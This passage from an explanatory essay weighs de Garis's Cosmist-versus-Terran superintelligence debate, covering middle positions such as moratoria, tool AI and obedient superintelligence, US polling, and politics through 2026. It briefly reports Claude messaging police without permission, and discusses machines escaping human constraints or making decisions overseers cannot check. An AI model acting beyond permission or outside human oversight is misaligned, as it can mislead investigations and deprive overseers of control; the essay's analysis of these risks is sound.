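This table is useful to Cosmists too, because their project can fail even though human extinction isn't the outcome they most want to avoid. The machines might feel nothing or use the galaxy's energy for something pointless, or a war might kill everyone before the machines are built. If the chance of such a failure starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, a Cosmist should wait about 29 years. If there were no other danger, a century spent learning whether machines can be conscious would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success by only one part in ten million. A Cosmist has good reason to hurry only if they would accept any artilect, research can't improve the odds, or some other disaster is close.

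About two billion people alive today would die during those 29 years of waiting, and a superintelligence might have saved some of them. On the total view, this is a small loss compared with the benefit of waiting, and many people will find that a good reason to reject that view.

### Is the whole subject a distraction?

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about superintelligence rest on weak science. He thinks these ideas let very rich people present their own power as a service to humanity while neglecting problems that already exist. In 2023, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues similarly criticized warnings of powerful AI and called for attention to what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and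 concentrating power.

Becker is right to distrust confident timetables for settling space, including the plan to dismantle Mercury in 31 years. But the argument from survival requires only an uncontrollable machine in a data centre, not a Dyson swarm. His criticism also has some force against *Astronomical Waste*, because anyone who takes 10^38 future lives literally will find almost any present suffering negligible. The case for caution doesn't depend on those lives, since a 1 percent risk of killing everyone now alive is already equivalent to 83 million expected deaths.

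Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks from AI draws attention away from its present harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, it made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions rather than spending, however. Governments and charities have limited budgets, and money they spend on preventing extinction can't also help people who have lost jobs to AI.

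Some work addresses both current harms and the risks of stronger systems. The message Claude sent to the police could have misled a real murder investigation, and was also an early warning about a system that acted without permission. Requiring companies to find and report such incidents quickly would help people now and give researchers better evidence about what stronger systems might do.

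## Is there a position between building and forbidding?

Several positions lie between building a superintelligence now and forbidding it forever. Merging with the machines, dividing the solar system with them, and keeping a superintelligence under orders all depend on how it behaves once it exists. Delaying it or building only limited systems depends on human restraint, which is hard to maintain, but people could still correct their mistakes while they remained in charge.

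### Becoming the machines

The Cyborg route offers Cosmists minds far greater than ours, and Terrans minds that had once been human. De Garis thought most Terrans would refuse it. He expected parents to accept genetic changes that prevented disease or made a child slightly cleverer, but not changes that made the child so clever that they and the child could barely talk. Cyborgs would go far beyond that. He also expected richer countries to adopt the technology faster, which would divide people further. Even some Cosmists might turn Terran once they saw how Cyborgs behaved.

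Goertzel agrees that Cyborgs would not settle the dispute. Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* (2025) quotes him comparing a human joined to a superintelligence with a cockroach's brain joined to a human's. The article replies that a small early mind can shape the larger one it grows into, as childhood shapes an adult. That is a fair point if growth is slow, but much less reassuring if the implant outperforms the brain from the first day.

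De Garis probably exaggerated how far an implant would outperform the brain, because he assumed computers that give off no heat. A brain gives off about 20 watts. If its capacity is 10^16 operations a second, as de Garis estimated, an implant giving off the same amount of heat would add only about 0.2 percent with today's chips. At Landauer's limit, the implant would have about 700,000 times the brain's capacity, still far short of his trillion trillion times. Terrans might find a Cyborg with a modest implant much less alien. But a one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power as a 20-watt implant, so a machine outside the skull could easily stay ahead. Linking the brain to the data centre would help, but then nearly all the thinking would happen outside the person's head.

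Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, would avoid the skull by copying a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see this done for a human brain, though in decades rather than years. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet the best recordings capture the activity of about half of them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

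A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning them all in one year would take around 16,000 microscopes, even with faster equipment than researchers now use, and would destroy the brain. A program that emulates the brain would also need the rules by which synapses change. Without these rules, it might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could never learn, and if the rules were slightly wrong, it might resemble the original person after long use of a drug.

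The same analysis concludes that AI able to do any intellectual work will almost certainly come before brain emulation. Even with that AI's help, emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because neurons and chemical treatments can't be sped up. Each early emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run at normal speed, so there would be few of them. Uploading could therefore be an alternative to unaided AI only if people halted AI development first, and the halt would then provide most of the safety.

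Uploads could also be dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person could become extremely powerful by speeding up and altering their own mind, while losing touch with humanity. An upload's human origin is some reassurance about its values, but humans with power have often become dictators.

### Machines in space, people on Earth

De Garis considered a future in which people gradually got used to artilects, which then outgrew us and left. He called it plausible but "so terribly risky". Mindplex gives a more hopeful forecast, in which most artilects move to the stars and leave the solar system to people. Cosmists would get nearly the whole universe without Terrans losing their home. The artilects would keep a kind of embassy here for anyone who wanted to join them as an upload.

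It might not be enough for most of the machines to leave. If 1,000 machines each had a 99 percent chance of leaving, about ten would probably stay, and they would have the solar system's resources to themselves.

A treaty could instead give space to the machines and the Earth to people. It would also have to limit what the machines do in space, because they could block our sunlight or overheat the planet without landing on it. At first, people might enforce the treaty by threatening factories on Earth that the machines still needed. Once the machines had their own factories in space, they could break the treaty safely. Fearon described the same problem between countries whose relative strength is changing. A rival superintelligence could enforce the treaty for us, but only if it had a reason to.

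Otherwise, the machines' own goals would have to keep them away. It might be easier to give a machine the goal of staying outside a boundary than to teach it everything people care about, since a boundary is simpler to describe. But its builders would still have to align it, by making sure that it had this goal and would keep it while redesigning itself.

The two sides might not stay separate either. Someone on Earth could build another superintelligence, so the machines in space would have a reason to inspect our laboratories indefinitely. Terrans would survive under this arrangement, but they would lose the human dominance they wanted to preserve.

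### Waiting until it is safe

Many people who oppose building a superintelligence now would not forbid it forever. Mindplex cites a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to building such minds with present methods. A conditional moratorium could therefore give Terrans safety for now and leave Cosmists a chance to build a superintelligence later.

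Someone has to decide when the moratorium ends. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* refers to a delay until alignment "has been guaranteed". Taken literally, that delay would probably never end, because no test can show that the risk is zero. A workable condition would set an acceptable level of risk and name someone to judge whether the risk is below it. On the estimates in the last section, that level might be 6 percent for someone who counts only people now alive, and below 1 percent for someone who also counts future generations. Terrans could worry that companies would press the judge to approve a launch too soon, while Cosmists could worry that the judge would never approve one.

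The moratorium also needs enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to keep even nine of the most powerful AI chips where the authorities couldn't monitor them, and would back their treaty with military force. Mindplex objects that one clever person could make a breakthrough with a single chip or none, so only outlaws would have advanced AI. The objection goes too far, because having an idea is much easier than training a leading model, which takes a huge number of chips from a few factories. But it would become stronger as software improved. If the number of chips needed halved each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. The limits would have to become much stricter, unless researchers made superintelligence safe first.

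The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a much longer wait, which they call the "long reflection". Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself and keep it low. People could then take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what sort of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. They might or might not decide to create artilects, so neither camp would have to give up its hopes at the start.

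But someone would have to restrain every impatient group for the whole period. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year that one of them built a superintelligence, a thousand-year reflection would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting to the end. A government strong enough to lower that risk might also be strong enough to decide which conclusions people could reach. A reflection of a few decades would be easier to protect and would still give people far more time to consider the question than they have had so far.

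### Stopping at useful tools

People could get many of the benefits of AI from more limited systems. A narrow AI does one kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A tool AI may cover many subjects, but it only gives answers and leaves people to act on them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared tool AI to Google Maps, which finds a route and leaves the driver to follow it. Terrans could accept such systems if they stayed weak enough, while Cosmists would get faster science but no artilects.

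Companies would face strong economic pressure to go further, because waiting for people is slow. Suppose an AI takes one second for each step of a job and a person takes a minute to approve it. A company that stopped asking for approval could finish the job about 60 times as fast, and its competitors might have to do the same. De Garis expected similar pressure between countries, since a country that obeyed a limit on machine intelligence could lose sales to countries that did not.

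AI companies have already moved beyond tools to agents that do much of their work. A limit would remove the competitive pressure on each company only if it bound all of them. Many countries have banned human cloning, but no major industry depended on it.

Regulators would also need a way to tell when a system had become too advanced. One of de Garis's readers suggested putting each machine in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would call this murder. The test would also be a poor measure of danger, since an engineer could program a simple robot to pass it, and a machine that failed might still be able to design a plague.

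Even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous, because a user could act on its answers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks a superintelligence would probably speed up their discovery. Narrow systems are therefore safer than general tools if they don't cover dangerous subjects, though a company can probably earn more from a general one.

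### A superintelligence that takes orders

The leading laboratories say they intend to build very powerful AI that remains under human direction. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", but disbanded it the following year. If this approach worked, people could have the cures and the wealth without giving up control.

A middle position would require a machine that reliably obeyed and people who understood what they were asking it to do. If the machine made a million important decisions a day and its supervisors could check only 100, they would have to trust its account of the rest. The machine might then decide nearly everything, even though people still gave the orders.

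Obedience would not be enough either, because, as Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic problem is how much power the machine provides, whoever controls it. He makes the same point about brain enhancement, which might help people resist a rogue machine but could also give them new ways to harm one another.

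A strict Terran would object that no safeguard could eliminate the risk that the machine might stop obeying. Strict Cosmists would object to a machine that might obey forever, because de Garis did not count obedient machines as artilects, and Cosmists who want to create gods would hardly be satisfied with servants. If the machine were conscious, they could also call its obedience slavery. Most people don't belong strictly to either camp, and they should worry more about how much power such a machine would give its user than about either objection.

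### Goertzel's several futures

Goertzel wants people to build advanced AI soon and then choose for themselves how far to change. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) opposes forcing anyone to become something else and says that abolishing humans by force would violate the value of choice. People could stay as they are or take a "controlled ascent", expanding their minds gradually enough to experience the change.

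Goertzel's position is much kinder than de Garis's Cosmism, but it doesn't guarantee that humanity would survive. He would choose a joyful, free world without humans over a static, fascist world run by them. He thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely to arise, and that if one path to AI required massive destruction, there would probably be a better one. But he expects any permanent guarantee of human welfare to be very hard to obtain.

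People who stayed human would also have to avoid reducing the joy, growth and choice of others. Someone, probably a machine, would have to decide what counted as reducing them. A judge that cared mainly about growth might want the Earth's matter for a swarm and consider us very selfish for refusing to move.

More recently, Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, rejected both halting development, which he calls next to impossible, and proceeding carelessly. He wants thousands or millions of people to develop and govern AI together, and to teach it good values through work in education, health care and science. His own organisations build such systems, so he has a stake in the debate. He is right that developers won't choose an AI's goals at random. He also argues that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate, but humans, the most intelligent animals, kill other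 animals on an industrial scale.

Spreading control of a superintelligence among many people would make it harder for a company or dictator to seize that control. But if the superintelligence could give people instructions for causing a catastrophe, giving everyone access would do little to stop people from using them. It would also be unclear who could protect those who chose to remain human. In 2010, Goertzel raised the possibility of an "AI babysitter" that would manage dangerous technologies. It might protect people who remained human, but it would need power over everyone, which is hard to reconcile with spreading control widely.

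The positions give different answers to two basic questions:

| Position | May superintelligence ever exist? | Must humans survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Terran | No | Yes |
| Limited systems | No, while the limit lasts | Yes |
| Conditional moratorium | Yes, once it is safe enough | Yes |
| Long reflection | Undecided until people have reflected | Yes during the reflection, then undecided |
| Human direction | Yes, if it obeys | Yes |
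| Separation | Yes, away from the Earth | Yes |
| Cyborg | Yes, if people can become it | Yes, but perhaps in a very different form |
| Goertzel's Cosmism | Yes, and soon | Preferably, but not at any price |
| De Garis's Cosmism | Yes | No |

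## Has opinion divided as de Garis predicted?

Opinion on superintelligence is more lopsided than it was in de Garis's lecture halls, where audiences split about evenly. Most Americans want to delay it until people can control it, about three in ten would never build it, and few want it as fast as possible. De Garis was more accurate about rivalry between the United States and China. The war he predicted is still decades away by his timeline, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

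### What does the public want?

De Garis asked his audiences to vote yes or no on building artilects despite the risk of extinction. The nearest equivalent with a national sample is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October that year. The firm described superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best people at virtually all mental tasks and can design even better AI. It added that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

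Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop such systems, and another 34 percent would wait for scientific agreement that they were safe and controllable. Sixteen percent would let companies go ahead, either in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible. The firm classed another 16 percent as ambiguous.

The same opinions could have produced very different results in one of de Garis's votes, because he offered no way to answer "yes, once it is safe". Excluding the ambiguous group, the Cosmists would have won 20 percent of the votes if everyone who wanted to wait had voted no, and 63 percent if they had all voted yes. But his question stressed the risk of extinction, so most people who want proof of safety would probably have voted no. The public is therefore probably a good deal more Terran than his audiences were.

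The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5 percent of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this result that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the 95 percent includes people who were unsure and people who would leave development to normal business.

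Two-thirds of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23 percent called it a bad reason. These 23 percent are not necessarily Cosmists. Between 22 and 24 percent gave the same answer about each danger on the list, including AI that nobody could control. Some of those who called extinction a bad reason may have meant only that it would be bad.

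### How much does the wording matter?

Small changes in the options offered can turn a majority for a ban into a small minority. The clearest test is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute recruited them from online panels that people choose to join, which makes the sample less reliable than a random one. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's won easily against no regulation, some voters' least favourite option, but lost by about as wide a margin against mandatory safety standards.

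Two later polls used different questions about stopping. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave US adults four options for the pace of development. The firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

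| What people could choose | Share who chose to stop or wait |
|---|---|
| A ban until research proves stronger AI safe, or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |
| Stopping powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, or one of three other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% |
| The same temporary ban, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |
| Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams) | 68% |
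| Agree or disagree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (AI Policy Institute) | 82% |

Most of these people seem to want safeguards, and will accept a ban if nothing else provides them. The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill doesn't show that two-thirds of voters are strict Terrans, because the bill combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The majority was smaller on a simpler question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

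Some results barely depend on how pollsters ask. In February 2026, 63 percent of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a separate poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent said too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In an older experiment, YouGov changed the questions it asked before a question about AI risk and found about the same level of concern.

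The public's worries also differ from those of de Garis's Terrans. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI acting on its own. In polling reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about 8 in 10 adults said the government must keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One Minnesota truck driver in their article mentioned the *Terminator* films, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

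None of these pollsters asked whether creating a greater mind would justify the loss of humanity, which is the question that separates a Cosmist from everyone else. Nearly all the polls are also American, whereas de Garis made a prediction about the whole world.

### Are the people building it Cosmists?

People who work in AI or machine learning are more likely to support unrestricted development. In the 2025 survey, 52 percent of them did, compared with 39 percent of technology workers generally. The 52 percent figure is rough, because a survey of 2,000 adults can't have included many AI workers.

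Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and the public in August 2026. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In October, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

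Both groups reasoned alike about what would follow, since people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about how capable the machines would become. Events could settle that factual dispute within a few years, whereas de Garis expected a dispute about values that no evidence could settle. But these questions were about expectations, so they don't measure how many of Anthropic's staff would accept human extinction in order to build an artilect.

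Some insiders believe AI could kill everyone. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems were discussed earlier, left Google DeepMind in June and agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe their work could kill everyone.

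From outside, a company that keeps building under those conditions looks much like de Garis's Cosmists, though its staff usually give other reasons, such as curing diseases or keeping a less careful rival from getting there first. The leading laboratories may employ thousands of Cosmists if we count people by what they do, but only a small group, including some of the successionists, openly says that a successor would be worth more than humanity.

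De Garis eventually concluded that the votes he held split evenly because each person was divided. The best support for this comes from interviews with Claude users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same people. Claude users aren't typical of the public, but they came from 159 countries. The 2025 survey found similar ambivalence. Although most respondents wanted to wait or never build superhuman AI, 56 percent thought space exploration was a good reason to develop it, and 53 percent said the same about expanding human capabilities and consciousness. The second reason is close to the Cyborg argument.

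### Have the camps organised?

The nearest thing to a Terran manifesto is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that companies can develop it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 700 people signed it initially, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories.

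The statement's signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump. They seem unlikely to form a political party, because they agree on so little else and signing required them to agree on only one thing. The statement also isn't strictly Terran, since a Cosmist willing to wait could sign it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only required adequate safety measures.

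Petitions have a poor record of slowing AI companies. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt to some AI training, but Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

De Garis predicted that political parties would form around the question. Instead, campaign groups tried to influence the existing parties in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI seems to have decided few races. Candidates talked more about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots than about extinction, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

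The companies were also divided. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Voters do not divide neatly by party either. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted companies to show they could control AI smarter than humans before building it. About half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI.

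De Garis also had no camp for people who, like Becker and Gebru, reject the terms of the debate. O'Sullivan adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of machine gods makes company leaders look indispensable. Someone can reject those terms and still want strict limits on AI companies, so this position doesn't fit between Cosmist and Terran.

### Courts and governments

Opponents of advanced AI have turned to the courts rather than to weapons. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier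 AI Development* (2026). A win would achieve much of what the Terrans want, and even after a loss the nonprofits would have other legal routes and no obvious reason to give up on politics.

De Garis was more accurate about the momentum that military rivalry between the United States and China would create. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump resisted an AI slowdown that leaders of some AI companies had called for, over concerns that China would gain an advantage. The United States has also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022.

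The public cares much less about the race. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found that 80 percent of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. So governments and companies are driving development, as de Garis expected, and they don't need many Cosmist voters to do it.

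De Garis thought defence ministries would become strongholds of Cosmism. But a government can want the most powerful AI without wanting to create humanity's successor, and Chinese official writing now shows some of the Terrans' fear. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to slowing down, but China could negotiate about these risks with rivals who also fear them.

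### Has the dispute turned violent?

There have been threats and at least one serious attack, but nothing close to a campaign. *Wired* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of firebombing the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt.

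De Garis predicted assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, and he was right that some people would resort to violence. But he expected it to come when intelligent machines surrounded people and alarm was close to panic, and he saw it as a step towards organised war. One person acting alone is little evidence about the movement he claims to support. The share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Hardly any of them will ever attack anyone, and they can express their anger through elections and lawsuits instead.

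### How well do his predictions fit?

| De Garis's prediction | Events up to December 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The debate becomes mainstream by 2014 | Superintelligence became a subject of national polls and bills in 2025 and 2026 | Right, but about a decade late |
| Smarter household robots start the alarm | Chatbots and software agents started it | Wrong machines |
| Opinion splits about evenly | Most Americans want delay and control | Poor so far |
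| Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form | Campaign groups work through existing parties | Partial |
| US and Chinese rivalry drives development | Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down | Good |
| Opponents attack companies and their leaders | Individuals have made threats and attacked a home | Weak early sign |
| Terrans purge Cosmists and a world war follows | Neither has happened | Too early to judge |

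Whether most people are Terrans depends on how strictly we use the word. About 30 percent of Americans were strict Terrans in the 2025 survey, while a clear majority would forbid superintelligence for now. Most people hold the middle ground that de Garis expected to disappear, and the main dispute is about pace and control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

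De Garis's timetable for the machines looks too late. He expected the first signs of real intelligence in about 2030 at the earliest, after neuroscientists had worked out how the brain thinks. AI systems can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and their developers built them without waiting for that discovery. About half of the members of the public in the 2025 survey expected superhuman AI within five years. If they are roughly right, people will have to decide whether to build it long before the late twenty-first century.

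De Garis accepted that a very fast climb to superintelligence would leave the Cosmist and Terran camps no time to form. By his own reasoning, fast progress therefore makes his main prediction, a war between them, less likely, even if it makes his warning about the machines more urgent.

His theory is hard to test with a single poll. He said an even split would make the conflict bitter, but he also expected fear to turn most people into Terrans, so either result would fit. A better test would be to repeat the 2025 question every year. His theory implies that the share who would wait for proof of safety, 34 percent in 2025, should shrink as machines improve and people join one side or the other. If that share held steady while AI did more and more human work, it would count against his theory.

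Two other outcomes would be stronger evidence against de Garis's prediction. Countries might ban superintelligence and enforce the ban for decades through inspections, without killing anyone who wanted to build it. Or someone might build a superintelligence after a long public argument that never became a war. Either outcome would be harder for de Garis to explain than a surprise launch, because people would have had years to choose sides and still not fought.
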